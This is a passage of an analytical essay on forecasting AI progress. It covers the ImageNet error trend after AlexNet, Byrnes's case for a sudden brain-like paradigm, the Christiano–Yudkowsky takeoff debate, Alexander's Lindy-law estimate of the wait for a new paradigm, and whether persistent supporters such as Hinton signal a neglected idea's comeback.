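Similarly, neural networks had been improving for years at recognizing digits, speech and traffic signs, but nobody had entered a deep one in the ImageNet contest before 2012. To compete, a network had to learn from about 1.2 million photographs, and AlexNet needed two graphics cards to do it. Some of AlexNet's lead therefore came from earlier progress that the contest had not recorded. It is hard to say how much, because nobody knows what a good neural network would have scored in 2010.

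This mechanism partly supports the idea of stored-up progress. An approach held back by hardware can still produce a jump if its results don't count until they pass some threshold. But people who track the underlying measure can see the progress before the jump. Grace points out that the first intercontinental missile brought a jump in how fast a weapon could cross the ocean, which anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted.

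### A jump or a faster rate

A jump in level is a one-time gain, after which progress returns to its old pace. A rise in the rate of progress lasts. The two can look the same in the first year, and only later results separate them. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* covers the contest up to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winners for 2015 and 2017:

| Year | Winning error rate | Fall per year since the previous row |
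|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 21% |

The error rate fell by 36% in 2012, the year of AlexNet, and by an average of 33% a year over the next five years, so AlexNet's year was not exceptional. If the rate had kept falling by 9% a year from 2011 on, it would have been about 15% in 2017. If it had fallen by 36% in 2012 and then by 9% a year again, it would have been about 10.5%. It was actually 2.25%, mostly because it kept falling quickly after 2012.

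The revival was therefore mainly a lasting rise in the rate of progress, with a small jump at the start. The two often occur together. Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of AI Impacts' trends, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the best-known ceramic superconductor of 1987 was 140 years ahead of its trend, and the record temperature for superconductors then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41.

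The rate was faster partly because more people and money arrived. The ImageNet contest had 24 teams in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and 36 in 2014. Computing power for training grew by about 50% a year before 2010, in line with improvements in chips. From 2010 to 2022 it more than quadrupled every year, faster than chips were improving, so researchers must have been spending more and using machines that had previously done other work. In that sense there were unused resources after all, but the field took over a decade to use them.

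The closest thing to a sudden leap came in late 2015, when companies began training a few systems, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, with 100 to 1,000 times the computing power expected from the trend. Neural networks were no longer neglected by then, and the jump came from larger budgets rather than a missing idea.

Opinion did change suddenly. Li has written that most people in her field regarded the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass" before the 2012 result. A year later, the vast majority of contest entries used deep convolutional networks. Someone who had spent a career designing image features by hand had about a year to adapt, even though the error rate was only three to six years ahead of schedule.

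## Predictions that a new paradigm will arrive suddenly

A new idea can cause a sudden leap if computers able to exploit it already exist. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks AI is in that position now. He expects someone to discover how the human brain learns. The resulting AI could go from looking irrelevant to being superintelligent (far better than people at figuring out almost anything) within two years. Other forecasters expect weaker versions to come first and give years of warning.

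### Byrnes's four premises

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues as follows:

1. A better learning method exists. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million similar repeating units, and Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building a brain fit in the genome, and one brain design was enough to invent farming, science and rockets. He concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core".
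2. Language models lack this core. They get most of their ability from imitating human text, so Byrnes expects that they will never be able to found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year without human help.
3. The method will need little computing power. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, with about a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for language models in 2022.
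4. Little research will separate the method's first impressive results from superintelligence. He guesses 0 to 30 person-years of work, while *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, has millions.

The first premise is the best supported, since human brains do things that no AI can do yet. But the existence of a method is little evidence of how hard it is to find. The genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes, which leaves room for a very complicated design. Jeff Hawkins started from a similar belief about the cortex, and two decades of work did not produce a rival to deep learning. Byrnes could reply that Hawkins had the wrong theory. Byrnes says neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex, and that a correct and complete one would run on a computer and do what people do.

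Byrnes offers less support for the middle two premises. He says he believes the claim about language models but will not defend it in the essay, and he bases the claim about computing power largely on his opinions about what the brain computes.

Byrnes supports the fourth premise by comparing it with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it superhuman takes little extra work. He also expects about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers to supply the details once someone understands the outline.

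The argument works only if all four premises are true. Someone who gave each a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four together a 24% chance (0.7⁴).

### Rare breakthroughs and the Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes concedes that it is "rather rare" for a very profitable technology to make a sudden breakthrough that could have happened many years earlier. His exceptions are wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

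The suitcase and the bat show that people can overlook a simple idea for decades, but few people were looking for those ideas, while companies spend billions of dollars on AI. Bitcoin's design appeared suddenly in 2008, but its total value didn't reach a trillion dollars until 2021. Nuclear chain reactions first needed discoveries in physics. Byrnes accepts this and replies that AI may need a discovery too.

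He also used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, as an example. A $1 million prize had not produced a proof, and he wrote that billions of dollars might not have either. He did not think the proof had to be complicated just because it was hard to find.

In November 2026, 17 months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with the company's language model, Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check every step. Rubinstein (2026) describes four machine checks of the proof in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, including one with independently written software. None found an error.

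Byrnes can no longer use the hypothesis as an example of a prize that nobody can claim. The proof also gives some support to the people he was answering, who thought that billions of dollars would have solved the problem. The money went into general-purpose language models instead of this problem, but it led to a proof. He is still right that a long, unsuccessful search does not show that there is nothing to find, because the hypothesis was true for all 167 years in which nobody could prove it.

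It is less clear whether the proof is simple in hindsight. The Czech technology writer miho reports in *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* that it shrank from 17.4 million lines to about 76,000 in five days, which makes it much simpler but still long. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves one essential bound unproved.

The proof counts more heavily against the premise that language models lack something essential. Byrnes had predicted that they would remain everyday research aids, like search engines or code editors. In an early 2026 interview with Liron, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he said that they struggle more the further a task goes beyond anything people have done or written down. Nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. However, mathematics is an unusually favorable subject because software can check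 a proof. Nothing comparable exists for running a company, so Byrnes's billion-dollar test is still open.

### Whether a weaker version comes first

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, makes the best-known argument against a sudden arrival in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That version will be valuable enough to attract investment and people, who will make the easy improvements before a newcomer can make them all at once.

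Christiano reasons that if a company can raise a certain sum to build an AI that could take over the world, it would have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much six months earlier to build an AI that could transform the world but not take it over. He therefore expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. It currently takes about 25 years to double.

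Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the 2000s, responded in a debate with Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepts that a new technology usually has precursors but denies that their effects are proportional to how many of its ideas they share. He says nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. He also argues that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design but far less than a tenth of humanity's impact.

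Yudkowsky also compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor. Each generation of neutrons in a reactor produces the next, and the multiplication factor k is the size of one generation divided by the size of the one before. After n generations, a million neutrons become 1,000,000 × kⁿ. After 10,000 generations, that is about 45 neutrons if k is 0.999 and about 22 billion if k is 1.001. A tiny, continuous increase in k from just below 1 to just above it therefore turns decline into rapid growth. He thinks AI that improves AI could cross a similar threshold, and that the system that crosses it could be only hours or weeks newer than its precursor.

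Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, so it could go millions of years without making a small, valuable change. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful and would not overlook such a change for long. If one system could improve itself explosively in a day, he expects that another would have done it in a month several years earlier.

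Yudkowsky's historical cases vary in quality. Nuclear weapons were a large jump, as AI Impacts found. The Wright brothers' plane was the first of its kind to fly properly, but planes did not cross the Atlantic nonstop until 16 years later. He also cites AlphaGo, but Christiano answers that Go programs jumped when a large laboratory took over from individual programmers. That kind of jump is unlikely in a field where large laboratories already compete.

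Like Yudkowsky's cases, Christiano's, such as ships, computers and chess programs, are not a random sample. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", because each side can always answer one example with another. It also reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

The two men tried to find a bet that would distinguish their views. Christiano predicted that coding assistants, which he then considered almost useless, would improve gradually and earn steadily more money. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if they stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Developers have since released a long series of better assistants, and by early 2026 Liron, a lifelong programmer, hardly looked at his own code anymore. This fits Christiano's prediction well, but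 it barely tests Yudkowsky's view, which, as Christiano complained at the time, allows almost anything to happen before the final leap.

### Whether brain-like AI would be an exception

Byrnes thinks his new paradigm would be an exception to Christiano's rule. Language models were useful early because imitation gave them ready-made human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, so its weaker versions would be of little use. He compares its likely standing shortly before superintelligence to that of probabilistic programming today, which has a few commercial uses and some enthusiasts but gets little attention from anyone else.

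Anyone who followed aviation could see planes improving before the first transatlantic flight, even though the flight looked like a sudden advance. Researchers who followed brain-like AI might likewise notice it getting better at learning small tasks before it could do valuable work.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay raises the stronger objection that developers could make an early version of the new method useful sooner by training it on human text or attaching it to a language model. They could also use their enormous data centers to get an inefficient version working long before anyone found the efficient one.

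By Byrnes's own figures, a laboratory could train and sell a much less efficient version of the brain's method before anyone found the final one. GPT-4, the language model he uses as his yardstick, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. If the final version took a thousandth of that, or 2 × 10²², a version a thousand times less efficient would take about as many operations as GPT-4 did. A large laboratory already had enough computing power for that in 2022. Once it sold that version, the competition that Christiano describes would begin.

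The commenter also questions the comparison with AlphaZero. The commenter estimates from the records of a closely related Go program that going from the level of a skilled human player to far beyond the best one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. A company could find 300 graphics cards within days if the first human-level system ran on only one, but a 300-fold increase would take years if that system already filled a large data center.

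Byrnes's fourth premise therefore relies heavily on his third, about computing power. A sudden arrival is most plausible if a small group finds the efficient version of the new paradigm first, while the large laboratories are not looking for an inefficient one.

### Alexander's estimate of the wait

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the writer Scott Alexander estimated how long a new paradigm might take. He was responding to people who conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with the full range of human abilities, must be far away because language models will never become AGI. He argues that this conclusion does not follow even if they are right about language models.

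His method is Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Suppose an observer arrives at a random moment in the gap between two advances. The share of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If t₀ years have passed, the remaining wait is longer than t years only if that share is below t₀/(t₀ + t). So

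P(wait longer than t) = t₀/(t₀ + t).

The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years before Alexander wrote. The chance of waiting more than nine further years for an equally important advance is 9/(9 + 9), or 50%. The chance of waiting more than three is 9/(9 + 3), or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of such an advance within three years. The formula also gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years.

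Alexander considers the estimate cautious, because the number of AI researchers is growing very fast and AI can help them. The easiest discoveries may already have been made, but he thinks growth in a field's workforce usually makes up for this.

The answer depends heavily on which past advance the next one has to match. He lists six milestones on the road to modern language models, and applies the formula to the transformer and to modern deep learning. Applying it to all six gives the following:

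| Milestone | Years since | 25% chance of an equal within | Median wait | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning in language models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
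| Multilayer networks, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |
| Neural networks, 1950s | About 70 | 23 years | 70 years | 210 years |

The transformer is a new design for a neural network, not a paradigm with its own basic mechanism. Alexander's figure of three years is reasonable for someone who expects AGI to come from a different kind of neural network, but someone who thinks neural networks are the wrong foundation should use the last row, where it takes 23 years to reach a 25% chance. Alexander considers that view unlikely because the brain is also a neural network.

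### What a list of successes can date

Survivorship bias is less of a problem here than in the revival argument. Alexander wants to know when the next successful advance will come, so the dates of past successes are the right data, and the failure of capsule networks does not change how many years have passed since the transformer.

The list has a subtler bias, because Alexander chose its entries by tracing the ancestry of today's language models. Expert systems and support vector machines also changed the direction of AI research, but they are missing because those models don't descend from them. Including them would raise the estimated rate of new paradigms but lower the share that lead anywhere near AGI. The estimate also assumes that one more advance is enough to reach AGI. If an advance as big as the transformer had only an even chance of supplying whatever is still missing, the 25%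 would fall to 12.5%.

The rate of past milestones gives a cruder estimate. In the roughly 70 years since the first neural networks, there have been three milestones at least as important as the transformer, counting the transformer itself, or one every 23 years. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of another within three years is 1 − e^(−3/23), or 12%. That is about half of Alexander's figure, though he could reply that the field has grown so much that a 70-year average is too low.

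A forecaster cannot tell from these figures which idea will succeed. Suppose that 20 known candidates share half of the 25% equally, and the other half belongs to ideas that nobody has proposed yet. Each candidate then has a chance of 0.25 × 0.5/20, or about 0.6%, of being the next big advance within three years. The record of named neglected approaches, at 5.5% per decade, gives a similarly low 1.7% over three years. A forecaster can therefore expect a new paradigm soon and bet against each candidate on the list without contradiction.

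The next advance may not be a comeback. Of the milestones since 1967, only modern deep learning brought a neglected approach back to the lead. Researchers already working on neural networks produced the transformer, the chatbots and step-by-step reasoning, so supporters of approaches outside deep learning can take little encouragement from Alexander's estimate.

### How quickly laboratories could scale up a new idea

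Alexander also argues that a new paradigm would take effect quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he says developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centers now exist. If someone found a new paradigm in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to commit to it could soon train a model the size of a human brain.

He does not expect a leap like the one Byrnes describes. He thinks new paradigms have let progress continue when old ones stopped turning computing power into better results. He expects the next paradigm to take over wherever language models stall, and progress to continue at about the same rate.

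This is plausible for an idea that runs well on graphics processors, as the transformer did, but doubtful for one that does not. Capsule networks, for example, ran badly on standard chips even with Google's support. Researchers also invented training on human feedback during the five years before ChatGPT, which Alexander lists as a separate milestone, so more computing power would not have removed the whole delay.

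Alexander adds that leading laboratories will not risk new paradigms while language models keep improving, but will look through the available proposals if scaling stops producing gains. This fits poorly with his use of Lindy's law, because the date of a new paradigm would then depend on when language models stall, not on how long ago the transformer appeared. His claim also allows for Byrnes's scenario, in which a small group develops an idea that the large laboratories are ignoring.

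### Bets outside language models in 2026

The most prominent person to make such a bet is Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks in the 1980s. He has left Meta and launched a start-up, according to a January 2026 Financial Times interview quoted in Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026). The interview presents the move alongside his views on the limits of large language models. LeCun is not abandoning neural networks, since Alexander describes him as thinking that the first AGI may well come from deep learning, but not from language models.

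Other groups differ in how far they depart from the leading approach. SpikingBrain's developers still start from ordinary language models, while Ndea is pursuing program synthesis. The Thousand Brains Project, which works from a theory of the cortex, is the closest to what Byrnes expects. Byrnes studies how to make such a system safe rather than trying to build one, and he hopes that the people who are trying will fail until someone has solved the safety problem.

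Language models have meanwhile kept improving. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed ten weeks later.

Byrnes had already softened his position by then. He told Liron that he used to say language models would plateau, but that this was never the right word. He said they can keep improving, as chess programs keep getting better at chess, without ever matching the brain in some respects. He admitted that their abilities would probably have surprised him if he had been forced to guess beforehand, but he still expects a different paradigm to overtake them. His new claim is harder to test, because continued progress would refute it only if language models showed the abilities he thinks they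 will never have, whereas any continued progress would have refuted a plateau.

Better language models could help researchers find a new learning method, perhaps inside the same laboratories that would then scale it up, but they also raise the standard that a new method has to meet. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to struggle to attract money and attention until it can do something that language models cannot, and fewer such things remained in 2026. In 2025 he guessed that superintelligence would probably take 5 to 25 years.

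## Persistence and other signs of a good neglected idea

Even if a new paradigm arrives soon, any particular candidate is unlikely to be the one, so someone who wants to back a candidate needs a way to tell good ones from bad. The stubbornness of an idea's supporters is one tempting sign, because Geoffrey Hinton's is such a memorable part of the neural network story.

A supporter's persistence is weak evidence that a neglected idea is good. Of the 14 approaches that have not returned to lead AI, at least nine had a prominent supporter who stayed with the approach for 20 years or more. Steady improvement with more computing power is a better sign, and so is a run of wins in open contests, though these wins tend to come late.

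### Hinton as a student

Hinton began his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, was an eminent chemist who had switched to neural networks at about 40 but gave up on them around the time Hinton arrived. In a 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh, Hinton recalled that they argued constantly. He would promise to switch to symbolic AI if he had nothing working in six months, then ask for another six months when the time was up.

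Other students told him that neural networks were useless because they could not do recursion, in which a procedure calls itself partway through and later picks up where it left off. By 1973 he had a network that could. It drew a capital I by drawing a capital T, then returning to the I to add a stroke at the bottom. His first talk was about this network, and he doubts anyone understood why he had bothered.

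Hinton had good reason to ignore some of the criticism. Symbolic AI researchers believed for years that training a deep network would get stuck in a local optimum, a point where every small change increases the error even though a better solution exists. According to Hinton, they never checked whether this happened. An untested objection is much weaker evidence against an idea than one that experiments have supported.

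He also kept looking for better tools. On the podcast *Machine Learning*, he discusses how he realized early that graphics processors suited neural networks.

In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, also from 2024, Hinton advises young researchers to keep an unpopular idea until they know why it is wrong. He adds, "Most ideas you have like that, you are wrong." This advice is more careful than telling people never to give up, because it includes a reason to stop.

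In the same interview, Hinton traces his confidence to two childhood experiences. His atheist parents sent him to a Christian school, where he decided that everyone around him was mistaken. He also heard his father on a radio program about continental drift. Alfred Wegener had matched soils and fossils across oceans and found signs of glaciers in the tropics, but nearly all geologists at the time of the program still rejected the theory because they could not believe that continents moved. Hinton sees neural networks as a similar case, because the brain was evidence that such networks could learn.

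Continental drift is another famous comeback, so it adds little to an argument that already relies on one. The comparison is still useful in one respect, because Wegener had several independent kinds of evidence that geologists could have examined regardless of how strongly he believed his theory.

### Hinton's other bets

Hinton has held other ideas with similar conviction, and most of them have done less well. In the 1980s he and Terry Sejnowski developed the Boltzmann machine, a network whose units switch on and off at random. It learns by comparing how the units behave when it sees data with how they behave when it runs freely:

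Δwᵢⱼ = ε × (Dᵢⱼ − Fᵢⱼ)

Here Dᵢⱼ is the share of the time that units i and j are both on while the network is given data, Fᵢⱼ is the same share while it runs freely, and ε is the step size. If the shares are 60% and 40% and ε is 0.1, the weight between the two units rises by 0.02. Changing a weight requires information only about the two units it connects, which seemed realistic for a brain. Hinton told the Nobel Prize interviewer that he and Sejnowski found the method so elegant they were convinced the brain must use it.

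Learning was very slow because the network had to settle many times before anyone could measure the two shares. A simplified version that skips most of the settling helped start the deep learning revival in 2006. Hinton shared a Nobel Prize partly for Boltzmann machines, but he described them to the University of Edinburgh as "a great idea that never worked that well".

Capsules followed a similar course. Before the first capsule network paper came out in 2017, Hinton said he was back in a familiar position, believing in an idea that no one else believed in and having a series of papers rejected. Futurism's *We’ve Finally Created an AI Network That’s Been Decades in the Making* describes capsules as an idea he had been considering for nearly 40 years and quotes him as saying "We’ve finally got something that works well." In early results, a capsule network had halved the error rate at recognizing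 toys from different angles. According to the University of Toronto's *With latest AI research, U of T's Geoffrey Hinton aims to improve* (2017), he told the New York Times that "History is going to repeat itself", then added "I think."

Hinton said in an interview published by Synced (2021) that his group had expected capsules to be easy to get working with labeled examples. The work proved harder than that, and the group later switched to learning without labels and added a kind of transformer.

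Hinton (2021) then proposed a successor called GLOM in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*. GLOM gives each small patch of an image a stack of vectors, one for each level of the scene, such as nostril, nose, face and person. Patches of the same nose should settle on the same nose vector, and patches of the same face on the same face vector. These islands of matching vectors would form the parse tree that the original capsules failed to build. Hinton warns in the first sentence that the paper "does not describe a working system".

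| Idea | Hinton's commitment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks that learn their connections | Since 1972, against his supervisor's advice | Lead AI |
| Recursion in a neural network | First talk in 1973, still hoping to publish it in 2024 | Original version never published |
| Boltzmann machines | Convinced in the 1980s that the brain uses them | Too slow, but a simpler version helped in 2006 |
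| Capsule networks | Nearly 40 years by 2017 | Out of favor |
| GLOM | Proposed in 2021 | No working system in the original paper |

An investor who had backed every idea Hinton believed in would have done extremely well, but only because one of them was an enormous success. Hinton's confidence would have been little help in predicting which one.

In Hinton's defense, everything in the table is a kind of neural network. He was right about neural networks as a whole, though his judgments about particular designs were mixed.

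### How much persistence proves

To use persistence as evidence, a forecaster needs its likelihood ratio, which is the share of successful ideas that had a devoted supporter divided by the share of unsuccessful ideas that had one. Hinton's support for neural networks is one case for the numerator. Estimating the denominator requires examples of approaches that failed, or at least have not returned to lead the field.

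Douglas Lenat worked on Cyc from 1984 until he died in 2023. Jeff Hawkins has pursued his theory of the cortex for over 20 years. In *On Intelligence* he recalls that MIT's AI laboratory turned him down in the early 1980s, when he wanted to build intelligent machines by studying the brain. Hawkins would have looked about as promising as Hinton to anyone judging only by a long career and early rejection.

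Seven other approaches had supporters like this:

| Approach | Supporter | Length of commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy logic | Lotfi Zadeh | 1965 to his death in 2017 |
| Logic programming | Robert Kowalski | About 50 years |
| Genetic algorithms | John Holland | 1960s to his death in 2015 |
| Reinforcement learning | Richard Sutton | More than 40 years |
| Capsule networks | Geoffrey Hinton | About 40 years |
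| Genetic programming | John Koza | More than 20 years |
| Spiking networks | Wolfgang Maass | More than 20 years |

Cyc and hierarchical temporal memory bring the number of approaches with devoted supporters to nine of 14, or 64%. Even if every successful approach has a devoted supporter, the likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6. That ratio would raise the chance of a comeback from the 12% estimated from the historical record to 17% (from odds of 2 to 15 to about 3.1 to 15). If the other five approaches also had such supporters, the ratio would be 1 and the chance would stay at 12%.

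Counting absorption as success hardly helps. Under that definition, all four successful approaches had a devoted supporter, but so did six of the other 11, so devoted supporters were at most 1.8 times as common among the successes.

The list leaves out ideas that disappeared because nobody stuck with them, which makes persistence look less informative than it is. If there were 30 such approaches, only nine of the 44 failures would have had a devoted supporter, and the ratio could be as high as 4.9. But the starting chance would fall to about 4%, because Laplace's rule gives 2/47 for one comeback in 45 cases. Multiplying the corresponding odds by 4.9 gives a chance of 18%, almost the same as before.

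Persistence may help to separate ideas that people still pursue from forgotten ones, but it doesn't help much in choosing between capsules, Cyc and neural networks, because revival arguments usually come from persistent supporters. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since some people keep working on an idea until it succeeds, while others stay with an idea because it is already working. In Denrell's model, devotion can look like a winning strategy even when it only makes careers more variable.

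Hinton has also argued that students should persist in following their intuitions, because they will eventually succeed if their intuitions are good, and it doesn't matter what they do if their intuitions are bad. But it does matter, because someone with poor intuitions can still do useful work on a colleague's better idea.

### Yudkowsky and the opposite mistake

Annoyance with an idea's supporters is no better as evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky's October 2007 essay *The “Outside the Box” Box* is about people who want to seem original and all choose the same idea. His example was neural networks. He wrote that outsiders had been presenting them as the revolutionary alternative to logical AI for three decades, and that there was "Still no general intelligence". He added, "Talk about your aging hippies."

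AlexNet won the ImageNet contest five years later. Critics have since cited the essay, along with other writing from the period, as a serious failure of prediction. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that he was no fan of neurons and that artificial networks resemble brains the way a voodoo doll resembles its victim.

Defenders reply that the essay was about lazy originality and that Yudkowsky never said neural networks could not work. They say his main complaint was that nobody could see how a network reached its answers, which would make a powerful one hard to trust. Some add that almost everyone in 2008 thought success was far off and that the networks of the time lacked ingredients that later mattered.

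The critics have the stronger argument about the forecast. Someone who expected neural networks to lead AI is unlikely to have chosen them as the example of a tired idea. In 2023 Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 had gone beyond what he expected from stacking more transformer layers, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong. The defenders are right that the essay's general point still holds. Opposing the mainstream does not make an idea good, and the failure of logical AI was not evidence that neural networks would succeed.

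His mistake was to judge neural networks by the quality of the enthusiasm he heard at parties. Bad arguments for them were common in 2007, but popular ideas attract bad arguments whether or not the ideas work. It would have been more useful to consider that banks had been using neural networks to read checks for a decade, and that Hinton was showing audiences a new way to train deep networks on handwriting.

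One defender conceded that "we need faster computers" would have been a good slogan for 2007. The roboticist Hans Moravec had said something similar in *Mind Children* (1988), which used the growth of computing power to predict machines equivalent to humans in about 40 years. He could make that forecast without deciding which group of researchers was most persuasive.

### Getting better with more computing power

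Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) turns this into a general rule. He argues that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first but later holds the programs back. General methods that can use ever more computing power eventually win. He names two kinds, search and learning.

His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching huge numbers of positions, while many researchers had hoped to win with a better understanding of the game. In vision, researchers once designed programs to find edges or simple solid shapes, and deep networks later did better with far less built-in knowledge.

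In most of these cases, a general method won. To test the rule, we also need general methods that had plenty of computing power and did not become dominant. Genetic programming is one, since it assumes little about the problem and can use as many processors as are available. Koza's group built a cluster of 1,000 processors for it in 1999. Logic programming, which relies on search, is another. Japan's Fifth Generation project built parallel computers to speed it up.

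Sutton could reply that these methods did not improve enough as computers became more powerful. That is a reasonable answer, but it changes the test. A forecaster now has to measure how much a method improves with more computing power, not just whether it can use it.

Suppose method A has an error rate of 40% and makes a tenth fewer errors each time computing power grows tenfold. Method B starts at 50% but makes a quarter fewer errors each time.

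| Computing power | Error rate of A | Error rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% |
| 10 | 36% | 37.5% |
| 100 | 32.4% | 28.1% |

B overtakes A at about 17 times the original computing power. A researcher who tested both methods only at the smallest size would reject B, but testing at a second size would show B catching up.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable recent ideas help more as models grow. But supporters of any disappointing idea can use this finding as an excuse and say that it needs a bigger computer. A fair response is to ask for results at several sizes and see whether the gap narrows as the models grow.

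Neural networks had passed this test by 2010, when bigger versions of an old design set a record on handwritten digits. Capsule networks did worse as researchers added layers, which is a bad sign even if we ignore their current accuracy.

### Niches, contests and nature

A practical niche is weak evidence that a neglected approach will return to lead AI, even though customers are harder to impress than colleagues. At least 11 of the 14 approaches that did not return found paying customers or regular practical uses, from fuzzy controllers to business rules. Even if every approach that did return also had a niche, the likelihood ratio would be at most 14/11, or about 1.3.

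The kind of use matters more. According to the University of Edinburgh interview, the speech recognition work that Hinton's students did in 2009 had reached Google's Android phones by 2012. A neglected approach was displacing an established one in a large market, which is more impressive than finding a market nobody else wanted.

A working example in nature shows that a goal is possible, but supporters of at least half of the 14 approaches can cite one. The examples are the brain for spiking networks and hierarchical temporal memory, animals for reinforcement learning, insects for behavior-based robotics, and evolution for both branches of evolutionary computation.

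Hinton also uses a puzzle to argue for capsules. He likes to give people a pyramid sawn into two pieces and watch them struggle to put it back together. According to the University of Toronto, he attributes their difficulty to the way people naturally picture objects in three dimensions, which he accuses computer vision researchers of ignoring. The puzzle may reveal something about human vision, but it cannot show that capsules work the same way. Ordinary neural networks have also been more successful than spiking networks, even though spiking networks imitate neurons more closely.

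When researchers compare their own method with a rival, they may not try very hard to make the rival good. This probably inflated the early results for both capsule networks and evolution strategies. Open contests are fairer because each method's own supporters prepare it and the organizers keep the test answers hidden.

A single win can still mislead. In 1981 Lenat's program Eurisko designed a fleet that won a national tournament in a space war game, and it won again the next year after the organizers changed the rules. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with a complicated mixture of methods. Neither program's approach went on to lead AI.

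By the end of 2011, neural networks had won contests on different tasks, including handwriting and traffic signs, and wins on microscope images came later. From the record at that date, an outsider could have given a typical neglected approach an 8% chance of a comeback, or odds of 1 to 11. The early wins would have been useful evidence for updating that estimate. If such a run is five times as likely for an approach that will come back as for one that won't, the odds become 5 to 11, or a 31% chance. The factor of five is a guess. A factor of two would give 15%, and a factor of ten would give 48%.

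So the evidence could have justified taking neural networks very seriously, but not being certain they would succeed. It would also have come only a year or so before the revival, too late to help someone choosing a research career in 1995.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares neural networks shortly before the 2012 ImageNet contest with the three test cases now.

| Sign | Neural networks before AlexNet | Capsule networks | Spiking networks | Evolutionary computation |
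|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devoted supporters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improves with more computing power | Yes | No, deeper versions got worse | Partly, but more time steps use more energy | Yes, with larger populations, but at high cost |
| Practical niche | Yes, checks and speech | No clear one | Yes, sensors | Yes, engineering and code |
| Run of wins in open contests | Yes | No | No | No, though it has beaten published records |
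| Working example in nature | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Main objection | Largely untested | Tested and mostly confirmed | Tested mainly by calculation | Partly refuted for fine-tuning |

Every approach in the table has devoted supporters, so that row doesn't help in choosing between them. Neural networks stand out because they won contests, improved with more computing power, and had no known design flaw. Evolutionary computation comes closest, but its records depend partly on language models, and simpler methods match many of those records.

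The yes and no entries also don't show whether the competing approach was still improving. Air Street Press' *who remembers capsule networks* points out that many weaknesses of convolutional networks in 2017 were fixable, for example by training on altered copies of the images. Others shrank as hardware and software made larger networks easier to train. Capsules were designed to address real problems, but convolutional networks solved enough of those problems without them. The timing was luckier for neural networks in 2011, because the best image recognition programs had almost stopped improving.

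The signs overlap, so a forecaster should not multiply all their likelihood ratios together. Better hardware made neural networks more accurate, which then helped them win contests and attract customers. Treating accuracy, contest wins and customers as separate evidence would count much of the same progress three times.

### Why a field may want stubborn people

An idea that is unlikely to succeed can still be worth funding. A forecaster only has to estimate its chance of success, but a funder also has to consider what success would be worth, what the attempt would cost and who else is already trying.

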